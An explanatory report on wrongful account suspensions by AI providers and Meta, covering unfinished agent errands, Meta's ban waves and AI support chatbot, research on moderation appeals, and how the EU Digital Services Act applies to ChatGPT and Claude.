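OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse are personal agents that can act through a user's email and shopping accounts. Nobody appears to have documented what happened to a user's unfinished tasks after a provider suspended such an agent, so the following example is invented.

The translator has a Dot connected to her email, her calendar and an online shop. On Monday OpenAI wrongly suspends her account. Her mailbox, shop account and bank card all still work, because other companies run them. (She would be worse off if Google had disabled the account behind her mailbox.) But five errands were under way:

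| Errand | What happens after the suspension | What she needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel a free trial by Thursday | The trial becomes a paid subscription | The name of the service and the deadline |
| Agree a fee with a publisher | The publisher accepts the agent's offer and gets no reply | The fee and delivery date that the agent offered |
| Return a faulty printer | The return period runs out | Where the label is and the last day for posting |
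| Buy a train ticket if the fare drops below €60 | Nobody is watching the fare | The journey and the price limit |
| Groceries ordered on Sunday | They arrive, and the shop charges her card | The order number, in case she wants to change it |

She could do any of these herself in a few minutes, but she gave them to the agent so that she could stop thinking about them, and she may have forgotten the trial entirely. The publisher can't tell that anything is wrong either, because an email from a suspended agent looks exactly like one from an agent that is still working. If the agent promised the first chapter by Friday, the publisher will hold her to a date she has never seen.

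A purchase that the suspension interrupts is harder still. If the agent had pressed "pay" for the train ticket but not yet received a confirmation, she doesn't know whether she has a ticket, and she may pay twice if she buys another. A useful handover would therefore separate the errands the agent had finished, those it hadn't started, and those whose result is unknown, so that she knows to check the last group with the seller before repeating them.

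OpenAI could send her this list with the suspension notice without letting the agent keep working, which would be dangerous if a thief had taken over the account and ordered the printer himself. To keep a thief from learning where she shops and when she is travelling, OpenAI could check her identity before showing the list. It could also leave out the errands it suspects, so that a fraudster whose agent was writing to victims would not get their names back. Neither risk justifies hiding a free trial's deadline from the account's verified owner.

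She should also check which permissions the agent still has. The email provider gave it a token that lets it read and send her mail, and suspending the agent doesn't necessarily cancel that token. If OpenAI suspects somebody has broken into her account, she should revoke the permission in her email settings before she starts on the errands.

How much a user can recover after losing access depends partly on where the agent's notes are stored. OpenClaw, the agent whose users lost access to Google's Antigravity, runs on the user's own computer but uses a model hosted elsewhere. The AI Report's *Anthropic Clarifies Terms for Third-Party AI Agents, Impacting OpenClaw Users* describes how Anthropic stopped people from connecting it through a consumer subscription in February 2026 but still allowed connections with an API key. Anyone who relied on a subscription had to switch, even if they had never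 broken a rule before. They could pay for a key or choose another company's model, and they would still have the files on their computer, including any list of unfinished errands. A user whose agent runs entirely on the provider's servers depends on the provider for that list. Even a successful appeal would come too late for the free trial if OpenAI decided it on Friday.

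## Meta's mistaken bans and what research on social media enforcement shows

Social networks used software to police accounts long before ChatGPT existed, so there is much more evidence about their mistakes than about AI companies' mistakes. Much of it concerns Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Its users have lost accounts over accusations as serious as child sexual exploitation, and some who asked for help could reach only a chatbot.

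### Jasmine Ault's accounts

On 24 September 2026, Jasmine Ault of Toronto lost a 20-year-old Facebook account, an Instagram account from 2011 and a second one for her dog. According to The Canadian Press' *Canadian says Meta won't let her talk to a human* (2026), Meta gave her no warning, and five days later she still hadn't reached a person at the company. Its chatbots replied but couldn't solve the problem. She had no way to tell her contacts on the two networks that she hadn't blocked them.

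CBC News also interviewed Ault, and the blog post *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (SmarterArticles, 2026) summarises what she told CBC. She stayed up for about 26 hours trying to appeal. Within minutes of pressing the appeal button, she learned that Meta had closed her case and would not let her appeal again. The only reason Meta gave was that her Facebook account "doesn't follow our rules". Ault works in marketing, and her prospective clients could no longer see her portfolio.

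Nobody outside Meta knows why it banned Ault. She suspects a hacker, because she had found a record of suspicious login attempts and Meta's records linked her phone number to someone in India. If she is right, Meta may have correctly spotted a violation but punished the wrong person. Reviewing the offending posts again would not reveal that mistake. A reviewer would need to check Meta's records of who had logged in.

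### The ban waves of 2025 and 2026

In June 2025 a Meta spokesperson, Andy Stone, admitted to "a technical error that impacted some Facebook Groups", after groups about subjects such as parenting and birdwatching received violation notices. Owners of individual accounts complained too, and more than 500 people contacted the BBC, according to its report, which Slashdot quotes. Meta denied having a wider problem on Facebook or Instagram, although it often reversed a ban when the BBC asked about it. These complaints can't show how common the mistakes were, because some of the people may have broken the rules and many others who were wrongly banned won't have contacted the BBC.

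Meta accused many of the banned users of sexually exploiting children. Madison Archer, an Australian beautician, had spent nine years building her business account on Instagram. In June 2025 she posted a video of herself with her daughter, and Meta permanently disabled the account. According to SmarterArticles, she appealed immediately and lost, and Meta restored the account and apologized only after ABC News in Australia contacted the company. Talon Doak, a DJ in Calgary, told CTV News that Meta had promised a decision on his appeal in one or two days, but he was still waiting after about 130 days. Some of the people who wrote to the BBC feared police involvement, which was reasonable, since the San Francisco police had investigated the father whose medical photos Google flagged.

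Other users lost their livelihoods over alleged fraud. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, retells a New York Times report about Camille Hanson, who ran an English-teaching business from Portugal with her husband. The couple had nearly a million followers. In March 2026 Meta accused her of fraud and deception. She appealed, and a week later Meta told her, "You cannot request another review of this decision." In Brazil, a Meta AI system flagged three job listings as fraudulent on the Facebook page of Gazeta de Vargem Grande, a small newspaper. LatAm Journalism Review's *Meta's AI support leaves deplatformed journalists talking to a machine* reports that the page had 45,000 followers and the paper's managers had verified the jobs with the companies offering them.

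Some users lost their accounts again after Meta restored them. A dress shop owner regained her Instagram accounts after the BBC intervened, but Meta suspended her personal one again five minutes later. A user named Martinez won an appeal, lost her page again and had to win a second appeal, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Facebook, Instagram pages disabled after being wrongly accused of 'child endangerment'*. Her case shows that ordinary appeals sometimes work. It also suggests that Meta restored the page without fixing whatever had caused the flag, so the same systems could flag it again.

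### Meta's figures on its mistakes

In January 2025 Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, wrote that one or two of every ten content removals by the company may have been mistakes. By May, Meta reported that it had roughly halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States. According to a later Meta report cited by SmarterArticles, the company wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the content people produced on Facebook and Instagram in one quarter.

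The last figure is a share of all posts, while Kaplan's was a share of removals, so comparing them doesn't show whether Meta improved. If Meta removed two million of a billion posts, and 400,000 of those removals were mistakes, both figures could be true. Both also concern posts, and Meta could be better or worse at judging accounts.

Meta spokesman Daniel Roberts said the company's new AI moderation tools catch 10% more violations than human staff do, with 13% fewer mistakes. He added that older tools had banned all five accounts the Times asked about. If so, those cases are weak evidence about the new tools, but they reflect poorly on the older ones and on the appeals that failed to correct their mistakes.

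Total mistakes can also rise despite a 13% lower error rate if cheaper reviews lead the company to do more of them. If people get 5% of 100,000 decisions wrong, they make 5,000 mistakes. Software with a 13% lower error rate would make 8,700 mistakes in 200,000 decisions. Roberts's comparison doesn't include the underlying error rate, so outsiders can't calculate how many users Meta still bans by mistake.

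### What Meta's support assistant can do

Meta began rolling out its AI support assistant worldwide in March 2026. Meta (2026) says the assistant can resolve account problems "from start to finish" and usually replies in under five seconds. On Facebook it can reset a password, change privacy settings and report a scam or an impersonator. It can also explain why Meta removed a post, show the user's appeal options and track an appeal.

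These services are useful, and a chatbot is a sensible way to provide them, since someone who has forgotten a password doesn't need a person. But Meta doesn't list overturning bans or referring banned users to an employee among the assistant's abilities. According to Meta's *Customer support* page, the assistant is available everywhere to people who are logged in, but only in "select cases" in the United States and Canada to people who are logged out, so it is less available to people who have lost access to their accounts.

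A chatbot that returns an account to anyone with a convincing story will also give some accounts to thieves. In May 2026, Constantin reports, hackers used Meta's AI customer-service chatbot against 34,000 Instagram accounts. Meta could still let the chatbot collect a banned user's explanation and send it to someone with the power to reverse the ban.

It is unclear how many people at Meta do this work. Constantin reports that Meta planned to give AI more power over both bans and appeals, and later laid off thousands of employees, including people who had done that work. But in its March announcement, Meta promised that people would "continue to play a key role" in appeals against disabled accounts. Both could be true if employees set the rules and handle the hardest cases while software decides the rest. Meta didn't promise that a person would read every appeal. In *Making it Easier to Access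 Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025), Meta admitted that its support "hasn't always met expectations" and said that AI was helping it decide eligible appeals sooner, though speed wasn't the problem in Ault's case.

### Paying for help or calling a journalist

Meta sells a subscription called Meta Verified that includes 24-hour support by email or chat. Ault paid $14.99 for it, hoping to reach a person. CBC reported that she got another chatbot, which closed her ticket because she had "reached her limit of support interactions". John Kosich, a television reporter in Cleveland, found that the subscription was the best way to get his account restored, CTV News reported, but Meta disabled the account again a few days later.

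Two customers are too few to show how often the subscription helps. Banned users may need a new account to buy it, but Meta forbids them to create one. Some users told the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions, that they had opened a new account to pay for support and then lost that one too.

Press attention has a better record. Athenia Rodney, who runs the group JuneteenthNY, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers had seized them. She sent Meta her identity documents, complained to the Federal Trade Commission and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, but nothing worked until the Times intervened. Journalists' high success rate shows that Meta could correct these mistakes once somebody there reviewed them properly, and that the usual appeal had not led to such a review. It doesn't show that most banned users are innocent, because journalists choose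 the most convincing cases.

### The No Kings suspension

Attention also brought a quick reversal on 17 October 2026. *Meta shuts down "No Kings" account during major anti-Trump protest* (Legum, 2026) reports that Instagram suspended the main account of No Kings, a protest movement against President Trump, during a day of nationwide demonstrations. The account was back after about 90 minutes, but the group couldn't post until after 5 p.m., about three and a half hours after the suspension began. Someone organising a protest that afternoon could hardly make up for those hours the next day.

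Meta apologised and gave two explanations. Stone first said that accounts which post, share or comment very frequently can trigger automated systems. No Kings replied that it had posted only a handful of times in the previous 24 hours. Stone then said that security systems had detected "a Claude tool reading profiles, posts, and hashtags" in intense bursts, at about four times the earlier volume. This second explanation concerns reading rather than posting, so an appeal answering the first would not have addressed it. If the second is correct, the group lost its account with one company because it used another company's AI, much as some people lost access to Antigravity because they used OpenClaw.

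Legum sees the suspension as one of several mistakes that hurt Trump's critics, and points to Meta's close relationship with the Trump administration. Meta didn't answer when he asked whether the administration had contacted it about No Kings. Legum has no direct evidence that politics caused the suspension, and a badly tuned limit on automated reading would also explain it.

The Oversight Board (2026) said that Meta's mistake-prevention systems should have caught the error. It asked why the group wasn't in cross-check, a programme in which a person reviews a decision against an important account before Meta acts. That protection makes sense for a group whose suspension could disrupt an election campaign, but it wouldn't help Ault or the Hansons, because Meta gives it only to prominent people.

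### The Oversight Board's cases on bans

Meta created the Oversight Board to review its decisions about content. The Board's rules don't let users appeal to it over a disabled account, but in June 2026 it ruled on a permanent ban for the first time, in a pilot case that Meta had referred. Its decision, *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures*, concerns an Instagram user with more than 70,000 followers who had posted pictures of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. The Board upheld the ban but criticised Meta for leaving the threats online until the journalist complained to employees she knew.

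The Board found that the delay was unfair to the account holder too, since an earlier response might have given him more chances to change. Meta had restricted his account ten times, seven of them for 30 days, but he lost only the ability to broadcast live. Meta doesn't temporarily suspend Instagram accounts for breaking its content rules, so a user can go straight from losing a feature he may never use to losing his account. The Board suggested a read-only period, in which the user can see the account but not post.

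It also found the rules hard to follow. According to one Meta page, a user may face a 30-day restriction on creating content after five strikes, but according to another, the threshold is ten. Some violations lead to a permanent ban the first time, but Meta's examples of these were incomplete and hard to distinguish from severe strikes.

More than 750 people sent comments that met the Board's conditions. Many said that they had been unable to appeal or had never learned why Meta banned them. Others said that Meta had refused their appeals within moments. The Board called the evidence on appeals anecdotal, and people with a grievance were the most likely to comment, but it sensibly concluded that repeating the same automated process with the same inputs is not an effective appeal. Users should be able to give written reasons, and a person should review borderline cases, especially where one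 violation is enough for a ban. The Board also asked Meta to publish how many accounts it disables under each rule, which Anthropic doesn't do for Claude either.

The Board made no formal recommendations because the case was a pilot. Meta promised to respond in two months, according to Poynter's *A hyperlocal news page falls victim to Facebook’s AI* (2026), but it appears not to have done so by early December.

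On 2 December the Board announced another case about a ban in *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026). The account had posted nothing except a profile picture of Romanian fascist and authoritarian leaders, and its name contained a racial slur. A human reviewer decided that the picture broke Meta's rules, and the owner never appealed. Meta referred this case too. Both cases raise questions about whether a ban is proportionate, but neither concerns a user who says that Meta accused her of something she didn't do. Most of the 750 commenters wanted the Board to examine that kind of case, but it may never get one as long as Meta chooses the cases.

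### Do reasons and appeals work?

Better procedure might make people feel fairly treated, make them less likely to break the rules again, or make decisions more accurate. Most of the research on social networks measures whether people feel fairly treated.

Sarah Myers West (2018), in *Censored, suspended, shadowbanned*, analysed survey responses from 519 users who had experienced moderation. Without a proper explanation, they developed folk theories, blaming other users' reports, political bias or an algorithm. The respondents were not a random sample, and the survey couldn't establish who was right. But people banned from AI services form theories too. Noah Dunnagan blamed Antigravity for his Google suspension, and ChatGPT subscribers suspected that changing plans had triggered their bans. Blaming other users' reports is less plausible for AI services, because a private chat has no audience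 to report it.

For *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?* (2019), Shagun Jhaver and colleagues surveyed 907 Reddit users within hours of a post's removal. Only 18% agreed that the removal was appropriate, and 37% didn't understand the reason for it. Those who had received an explanation were more likely to consider the removal fair and to say they would post again. Perhaps the explanation changed their minds, but moderators may also be more likely to explain the removals that are easiest to justify.

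A second study by Jhaver, Amy Bruckman and Eric Gilbert (2019), *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, looked at what people did afterwards. In a dataset of 32 million Reddit posts, users who had received explanations had lower odds of having later posts removed than users who hadn't. Explanations from human moderators had no significant advantage over those from bots, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to automate explanations for millions of decisions. Moderators had not chosen at random whom to inform, however, so the regressions can't prove that explanations caused the lower odds.

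These results probably carry over to warnings from an AI company. A user who learns that her subscription doesn't cover OpenClaw can disconnect it, just as a Reddit user can learn a community's rules. The results apply much less to permanent bans, which leave no later behaviour to improve, or to innocent users, who have nothing to correct. The translator whose fictional bomber looked like a real one, for example, needs an explanation so that she can win her appeal.

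*"At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants"* (Kristen Vaccaro, Christian Sandvig and Karrie Karahalios, 2020) reports an online experiment on automated moderation that compared several ways of appealing with having no appeal. None of the appeal processes improved people's views of the decision's fairness, accountability or trustworthiness, or their sense of control. In their written appeals, participants disputed the decision itself, the use of automation and the whole aim of moderating content.

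That result is discouraging for anyone who hopes a well-designed form will win users over. But people in an experiment have less at stake than someone who has lost 20 years of photos, and the experiment didn't measure whether appeals correct mistakes. An appeal that restores Ault's account is worth having even if she still thinks badly of Meta.

Many banned users want a human reviewer above all. In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, Christina Pan and colleagues (2022) showed American Facebook users moderation decisions, each randomly attributed to paid contractors, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of users. People saw expert panels as more legitimate than algorithms or juries, but whether they agreed with the decision mattered more than who had made it. This probably holds for AI accounts too, so a company that replaces its software with hurried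 contractors may gain little goodwill if the contractors make the same mistakes.

The most useful study for AI companies is an experiment on real bans. Shubham Atreja and colleagues (2024) built *AppealMod*, a system that asks banned Reddit users for more information before a moderator sees their appeal. They tested it for four months in a community of more than 29 million users, randomly assigning appeals to the new process or the old one. Moderators had to look at only 30% of the appeals in the new process, because the other users didn't complete it. The moderators still granted roughly as many appeals as in the control group.

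The questions therefore seem to have discouraged mainly people who would have lost anyway. If the same happened at Anthropic, its 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026 would fall to about 119,000, and reviewers could spend over three times as long on each. But Reddit moderators sometimes forgive people who did break a rule, so a granted appeal doesn't prove the ban was a mistake. Spammers can also now get a language model to fill in the form, so it would deter fewer of them.

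None of these experiments measured how accurately an AI reviewer decides appeals compared with a person, and we can't yet learn this from public records. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, studied the moderation records that eight large networks submit under EU law, which numbered 630 million for the second half of 2025 alone. All eight networks' data had quality problems. Earlier research that they review found that Facebook and Instagram reported heavy use of solely automated moderation in their summaries but described the corresponding individual decisions as not fully automated. Until the summaries and individual records agree, nobody can use them to work out whether a human reviewer makes Meta's decisions more accurate.

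### Who loses more posts and accounts

Mistakes may also fall more heavily on some groups. *Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences for Conservative, Transgender, and Black Social Media Users* (Oliver Haimson and colleagues, 2021) describes a survey of social media users about posts and accounts they had lost. Conservative, transgender and Black users all reported more removals than others, but for different kinds of content. Conservatives often lost posts that sites prohibited, such as misinformation or hate speech. Transgender users lost posts that followed the rules but that sites had labelled as adult content, and Black users often lost posts about racism.

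A higher removal rate therefore doesn't by itself prove unfair treatment, since one group may break the rules more often. The study also relies on users' own accounts of what they posted, and users tend to judge their own posts generously. Still, the pattern for Black and transgender users fits a known weakness of classifiers, which can mistake a discussion of abuse for abuse.

Some of this depends on posting in public, where hostile strangers can report a transgender user until a moderator gives in. Strangers can't do that to a private conversation with Claude, but a classifier can still misclassify one. If a Black user pastes in racist messages he has received and asks for help writing a complaint, his conversation contains the same slurs that a harasser's would. An AI company could test for this error without collecting anyone's race or gender by running its classifier on invented pairs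 of conversations in which a victim and an abuser use the same words.

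## The EU Digital Services Act and how far it reaches AI chatbots

Jasmine Ault, who lost her Facebook and Instagram accounts in Toronto, would have had more rights in Berlin. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), a large social network that bans someone over a post must explain why, allow a free appeal for at least six months, and have qualified staff supervise the appeal decision. The Act also applies to foreign companies that offer services in the EU. But its strongest rights cover services that publish what users write, and most of what people type into a chatbot is private.

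### The Act's categories

The Act regulates intermediary services, which carry or store information that other people provide. An internet access provider is a "mere conduit" because it only transmits information. A caching service keeps temporary copies to speed up transmission. A hosting service stores information "provided by, and at the request of" a user, as a cloud drive does.

An online platform is a hosting service that also spreads the information it stores to the public at the user's request. The public means a potentially unlimited number of people, so a site that requires registration still counts if it admits everyone automatically. The definition excludes publishing features that are minor, purely ancillary to another service and technically inseparable from it, such as the comments under articles in an online newspaper.

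Under the Digital Services Act, an online search engine is an intermediary service that lets people search, in principle, all websites. The European Parliament and Council did not specify whether it is a conduit, a cache or a host. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) argue in *Between search and platform* that it is a host because it stores people's queries to personalise their results, but they acknowledge that scholars disagree. The classification matters to banned users because only hosts have to give reasons for a ban.

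| Article | What the provider must do | Which providers it binds |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Offer users a contact point that doesn't rely solely on automated tools | All intermediary services |
| 14 | Explain its restrictions in its terms and enforce them proportionately | All intermediary services |
| 17 | Send a statement of reasons | Hosting services, including online platforms |
| 20 | Run a free internal appeal | Online platforms, except small companies |
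| 21 | Engage in good faith with an out-of-court dispute settlement body | Online platforms, except small companies |
| 23 | Suspend repeat offenders after a warning | Online platforms, except small companies |

### Proportionate enforcement

Article 14 requires a provider to explain in its terms how it restricts the information users provide, including how it uses algorithms and human review, and to describe its complaint procedure. The provider must apply those restrictions in a "diligent, objective and proportionate manner", with due regard to users' fundamental rights, such as freedom of expression.

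This resembles the weighing in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, except that it binds private companies. But Article 14 contains no scale of penalties, so providers and regulators can easily disagree about particular cases.

OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* are more generous to users than its terms for the rest of the world. OpenAI may suspend or terminate a European user's access for a violation only if it determines, "acting reasonably and objectively", that a violation occurred. It also promises to make reasonable efforts to warn users before terminating their accounts, so that they can export their data, unless a warning would be inappropriate, harmful or illegal.

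### Statements of reasons and their limits

Article 17 requires the statement of reasons to reach the user no later than the day the restriction begins. It must include:

- what the restriction is and, where relevant, how long it lasts;
- the facts and circumstances behind the decision;
- whether the provider used automated tools to find the content or make the decision;
- the law or contract term at issue, and why the content breaks it;
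- how the user can challenge the decision.

The statement must be as precise as reasonably possible in the circumstances and must let the user make effective use of her remedies. Meta's explanation to Ault, that her account "doesn't follow our rules", would fall far short of that standard. Under the same standard, a provider could probably withhold a classifier's threshold but not the date of the conversation the classifier flagged.

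The duty applies only if the provider restricts the user because information she provided is illegal or breaks the provider's terms, and only if the provider knows her email address or other electronic contact details. It does not apply when a court or public authority orders the provider to act against illegal content; Article 9 sets separate rules for informing her in that case.

Providers also don't have to explain decisions about "deceptive high-volume commercial content", which is roughly spam. This keeps spammers from using the notices to learn how the filter works. A user wrongly flagged as a spammer still has a right to an explanation, but a provider that trusts the filter's result won't send one.

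OpenAI's worldwide moderation policy says only that it "may notify" users, but where Article 17 applies, it must.

### Appeals and repeat offenders

Article 20 gives platform users at least six months to appeal from the day they learn of the decision. If a user shows that the content was allowed or that her conduct did not deserve the penalty, the provider must reverse the decision without undue delay. If it rejects the appeal, it must give reasons again.

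A provider can fully automate its first decision but not its decision on an appeal, which it must make "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff". This does not guarantee that a person will read every appeal. An employee who glances over a thousand automated refusals an hour might satisfy the wording but would hardly serve its purpose. Article 20 requires a timely decision but sets no specific deadline.

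According to the European Commission, platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users appealed internally since the Digital Services Act began to apply. Anthropic overturned about a tenth of the bans that users appealed in early 2026. The comparison is loose because the Commission's figure covers decisions about single posts as well as accounts, and a company that makes more mistakes will also reverse more of them.

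Article 23 requires platforms to suspend people who frequently provide manifestly illegal content, for a reasonable period and after a warning. They must assess each case individually, considering factors including the number of illegal items, their share of everything the user provided, their gravity and, if possible, the user's intention. Platforms must also temporarily stop processing complaints from people who keep filing manifestly unfounded ones.

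Article 23 sets a minimum response to persistent illegality, so it doesn't stop a platform from banning someone for a first breach of its own rules. A user who thinks a ban was too harsh has to rely on Articles 14 and 20.

Small companies, which EU law defines as those with fewer than 50 employees and no more than €10 million in annual turnover or assets, are exempt from Articles 20, 21 and 23. OpenAI and Anthropic are far too big to qualify. The exemption lasts for another 12 months after a company outgrows it, unless the service is designated as very large. A start-up with 30 employees and a public gallery of chatbots therefore has to give users reasons for its decisions but doesn't have to offer them an appeal.

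### Complaints to regulators and compensation

Suppose the translator whose thriller looked like a bomb plot lives in Germany. Under Article 53, she can complain to the German regulator that OpenAI has broken the Act. The regulator assesses the complaint and, where appropriate, sends it to the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, because OpenAI serves EU users through an Irish company. Coimisiún na Meán can order OpenAI to end an infringement, and the maximum fine is 6% of a company's annual worldwide turnover.

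The regulator's task is to decide whether OpenAI broke the Act, not whether the bomber was fictional. If OpenAI sent her no reasons, the regulator could order it to send some. Article 53 sets no deadline, so this route is of little use to someone with work due on Friday. MLex's *German regulator received 2,000 digital services law complaints in 2025* indicates the volume of complaints, though the figure covers all kinds of online services.

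Article 54 lets users seek compensation for losses caused by an infringement of the Act. Suppose OpenAI bans the translator without giving reasons, and she loses a €300 job in the first week. She takes three weeks to find out which chapter caused the ban, loses a €900 job in the third week, and then gets her account back within a day of explaining the plot. She could claim the €900, because a proper statement of reasons would probably have saved that job. To claim the €300, she would have to show that the ban itself broke the Act, perhaps because it was disproportionate. If OpenAI makes an honest mistake, explains it and corrects it quickly, it may owe her nothing under Article 54.

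The Act protects anyone who uses a service, including companies. This helps the translator because she uses ChatGPT for work, and EU law on unfair contract terms protects only consumers. But for business use, OpenAI applies the same liability cap in Europe as elsewhere and requires customers to file claims in San Francisco courts. The cap applies only as far as the law permits, and no court appears to have decided whether it can limit a claim under Article 54.

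### ChatGPT becomes a very large search engine

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. The threshold is an average of 45 million monthly users in the EU. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) puts the number of people using ChatGPT's search function at 159.1 million. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* gives a newer figure of 185.6 million for the six months to 30 September. Both figures exclude people who use ChatGPT without searching the web.

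The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* describes ChatGPT as "a hybrid service that qualifies as an online search engine". "Hybrid" is not one of the Act's categories, and the Commission did not explain which rules apply to the rest of the service. Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform* quotes a Commission source who said the conclusion would have been different if ChatGPT had been part of a social network, as xAI's Grok is. Two similar chatbots can therefore fall under different rules depending on whether they are part of a social network.

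The extra duties do not apply yet, because the Commission gave OpenAI four months from notification, until January 2027, to meet them. MLex's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox receive designations under EU’s DSA* (2026), a summary published that morning, gave the deadline as the end of November, but the Commission's announcement is more authoritative. ChatGPT was already subject to the general duties for search engines.

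### Does the designation create a right to appeal?

The appeal rights in Articles 20 and 21 of the Digital Services Act don't extend to ChatGPT, because they bind "providers of online platforms" and the Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine. Leaving search engines out looks deliberate, because the legislators named them elsewhere when they wanted to include them. For example, Article 14(5) requires very large platforms and very large search engines to publish a short summary of their terms, including the available remedies. OpenAI will therefore have to tell users about any appeal they already have, but Article 14(5) doesn't give them a new one.

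The duties that designation adds concern the service as a whole. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* lists assessing and reducing systemic risks, annual independent audits, an independent compliance function and more transparency. Slaughter and May, another law firm, also lists data access for approved researchers. Neither firm mentions an appeal for individual users.

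These duties might still help banned users indirectly. OpenAI must assess risks to fundamental rights, which could include faults that wrongly suspend many people, as happened in June 2026. The Commission could then press OpenAI to reduce the risk, perhaps by reopening appeals that reviewers refused on faulty evidence. Auditors may also find weaknesses. KPMG (2026) found that audit results for very large services were improving but that content moderation remained difficult.

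It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the risk assessment must cover. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not its private messaging, which suggests that ordinary chats might fall outside the assessment. But a provider must also assess "related systems", and they think there is a case for treating the chat function as one.

OpenAI could challenge the designation in court, as Amazon and Zalando did with theirs. Even if it won, Article 14 would still apply to ChatGPT's search function, and Articles 17 and 20 to any part of ChatGPT that meets their definitions, because none of these duties depends on having 45 million users.

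### What OpenAI and Anthropic accept

The Act requires providers to publish reports on their moderation, which give some idea of which duties each company thinks it has. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* lists five services: ChatGPT, ChatGPT Search, GPTs (versions of ChatGPT that users customise), the developer forum and the first version of the video generator Sora. OpenAI says users may challenge "certain moderation decisions" through internal complaints in accordance with Article 20. It therefore accepts that Article 20 applies to some of its decisions but doesn't specify which.

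Anthropic is more guarded in its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), which covers May to December 2025. It says that "some aspects" of Claude.ai fall within the Act but doesn't list them in this overview. Web search is presumably one of them, because the company describes how it and its search provider block illegal web addresses. It also mentions action against accounts. If Anthropic bans a European user over an ordinary chat, the user can't tell from this overview whether the company believes it owes them a statement of reasons.

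Size doesn't explain the difference, because a hosting service of any size has to give reasons, and any platform above the small-company limit has to offer an appeal. Anthropic calculated that it was well below 45 million monthly EU users in the six months to 31 October 2025, so the extra duties for very large services don't apply to it.

The reports should also show how often complaints succeed. Article 15 requires providers to publish the number of complaints, the grounds for them, the median time to a decision and the number of reversals. Neither company includes these counts in its written overview, since both put their data in separate spreadsheets that follow the Commission's template.

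OpenAI records warnings under "suspension", so its suspension total includes people who never lost access. It also counts each measure separately, so removing an item and closing the user's account count as two actions. Some of its median times are medians of other medians, not weighted by the number of cases each one covers. If it decided 1,000 spam cases in a median of one hour and two violence cases in a median of 99 hours, it would report a combined median of 50 hours, although nearly all users waited far less.

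Providers also have to publish indicators of how accurate their automated tools are. In its report for 2024, OpenAI announced a 42% improvement in its moderation model on a measure that combines precision (the share of flags that are right) and recall (the share of violations that the model catches). This figure doesn't show how many banned users were innocent. OpenAI also wrote that the violations behind account terminations were "typically" found through manual review and that a human agent reviewed appeals. That goes further than Article 20 requires, but it describes the company's practice in 2024, and users can't enforce it as a promise.

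Article 12 also requires both companies to give EU users a contact point that does not rely solely on automated tools. OpenAI names an AI chat interface as its contact point and also gives an American telephone number. Anthropic names the chat tool on its support page. Whether an AI chat meets the requirement surely depends on whether users can reach a person through it, which neither company promises on its contact page.

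### A ban over a public chatbot

Suppose the translator builds a GPT that polishes English thrillers. She writes its instructions, uploads a sample chapter about a bombing and publishes the GPT in OpenAI's GPT Store. OpenAI's software flags the chapter, removes the GPT and closes her account.

She has a strong claim to the full set of rights. She provided the chapter, OpenAI stored it because she asked it to, and any registered user could find the GPT. Lorente and Gardhouse conclude that public GPTs meet the definition of an online platform, and OpenAI includes GPTs in its EU report. She should therefore get a statement of reasons and at least six months to appeal. She could appeal both the removal of the GPT and the closure of her account, because Article 20 expressly includes decisions to terminate accounts.

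She could also take the dispute to an outside body under Article 21, if she can find one that handles chatbots. RTÉ's *Nudity, bullying and hate speech among complaints to social media appeals body* reported that Appeals Centre Europe covered six social media services and no chatbot.

OpenAI's best counterargument is the exception for minor features. A GPT can't run without ChatGPT, and most people who use ChatGPT may never open the Store. But the Store has a public catalogue, GPTs featured by OpenAI and a leaderboard of popular GPTs, so it looks much more like a place for publishing than a newspaper's comment section does. No court or regulator appears to have ruled on this.

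The answer could also change if she shared something only by link. Lorente and Gardhouse think that shared ChatGPT conversations do not amount to publication because no public directory lists them. That is debatable, because anyone with the link can open the conversation without her approval, and she could post the link on a website with a million readers.

### A ban over a private prompt

In the original example, the translator pasted her chapter into an ordinary chat that nobody else could see. A service must spread users' content to the public to meet the definition of an online platform. ChatGPT did not do this with her chapter, so Article 20 clearly does not apply.

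It is harder to tell whether Article 17 applies, because that depends on whether ChatGPT hosts her prompt. Lorente and Gardhouse argue that it does, because she provided the text and, by using a service that keeps her chat history, implicitly asked OpenAI to store it. They cite a contrary 2023 argument by Hacker and colleagues that large generative models are not hosting services, because users request information from them and the model writes the text.

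That objection is strong for ChatGPT's answers but weak for a chapter the translator wrote herself and expects to find again next week. Companies' behavior also gives some support for treating chatbots as hosting services. Article 16 requires hosting services to accept reports of illegal content, and OpenAI and Inflection AI both cite it when they invite such reports, Inflection in *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*, a page about its chatbot Pi. But OpenAI may have only GPTs and other shared material in mind, and a company can follow a rule that doesn't bind it.

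The argument is weaker if she used a temporary chat. OpenAI keeps those for 30 days, but she chose the option because she didn't want the conversation saved, so it is hard to argue that OpenAI stores it at her request. The argument is also weaker if the classifier flagged ChatGPT's reply, since Article 17 concerns information that the user provided. She didn't provide the reply, even though OpenAI's terms make her responsible for it.

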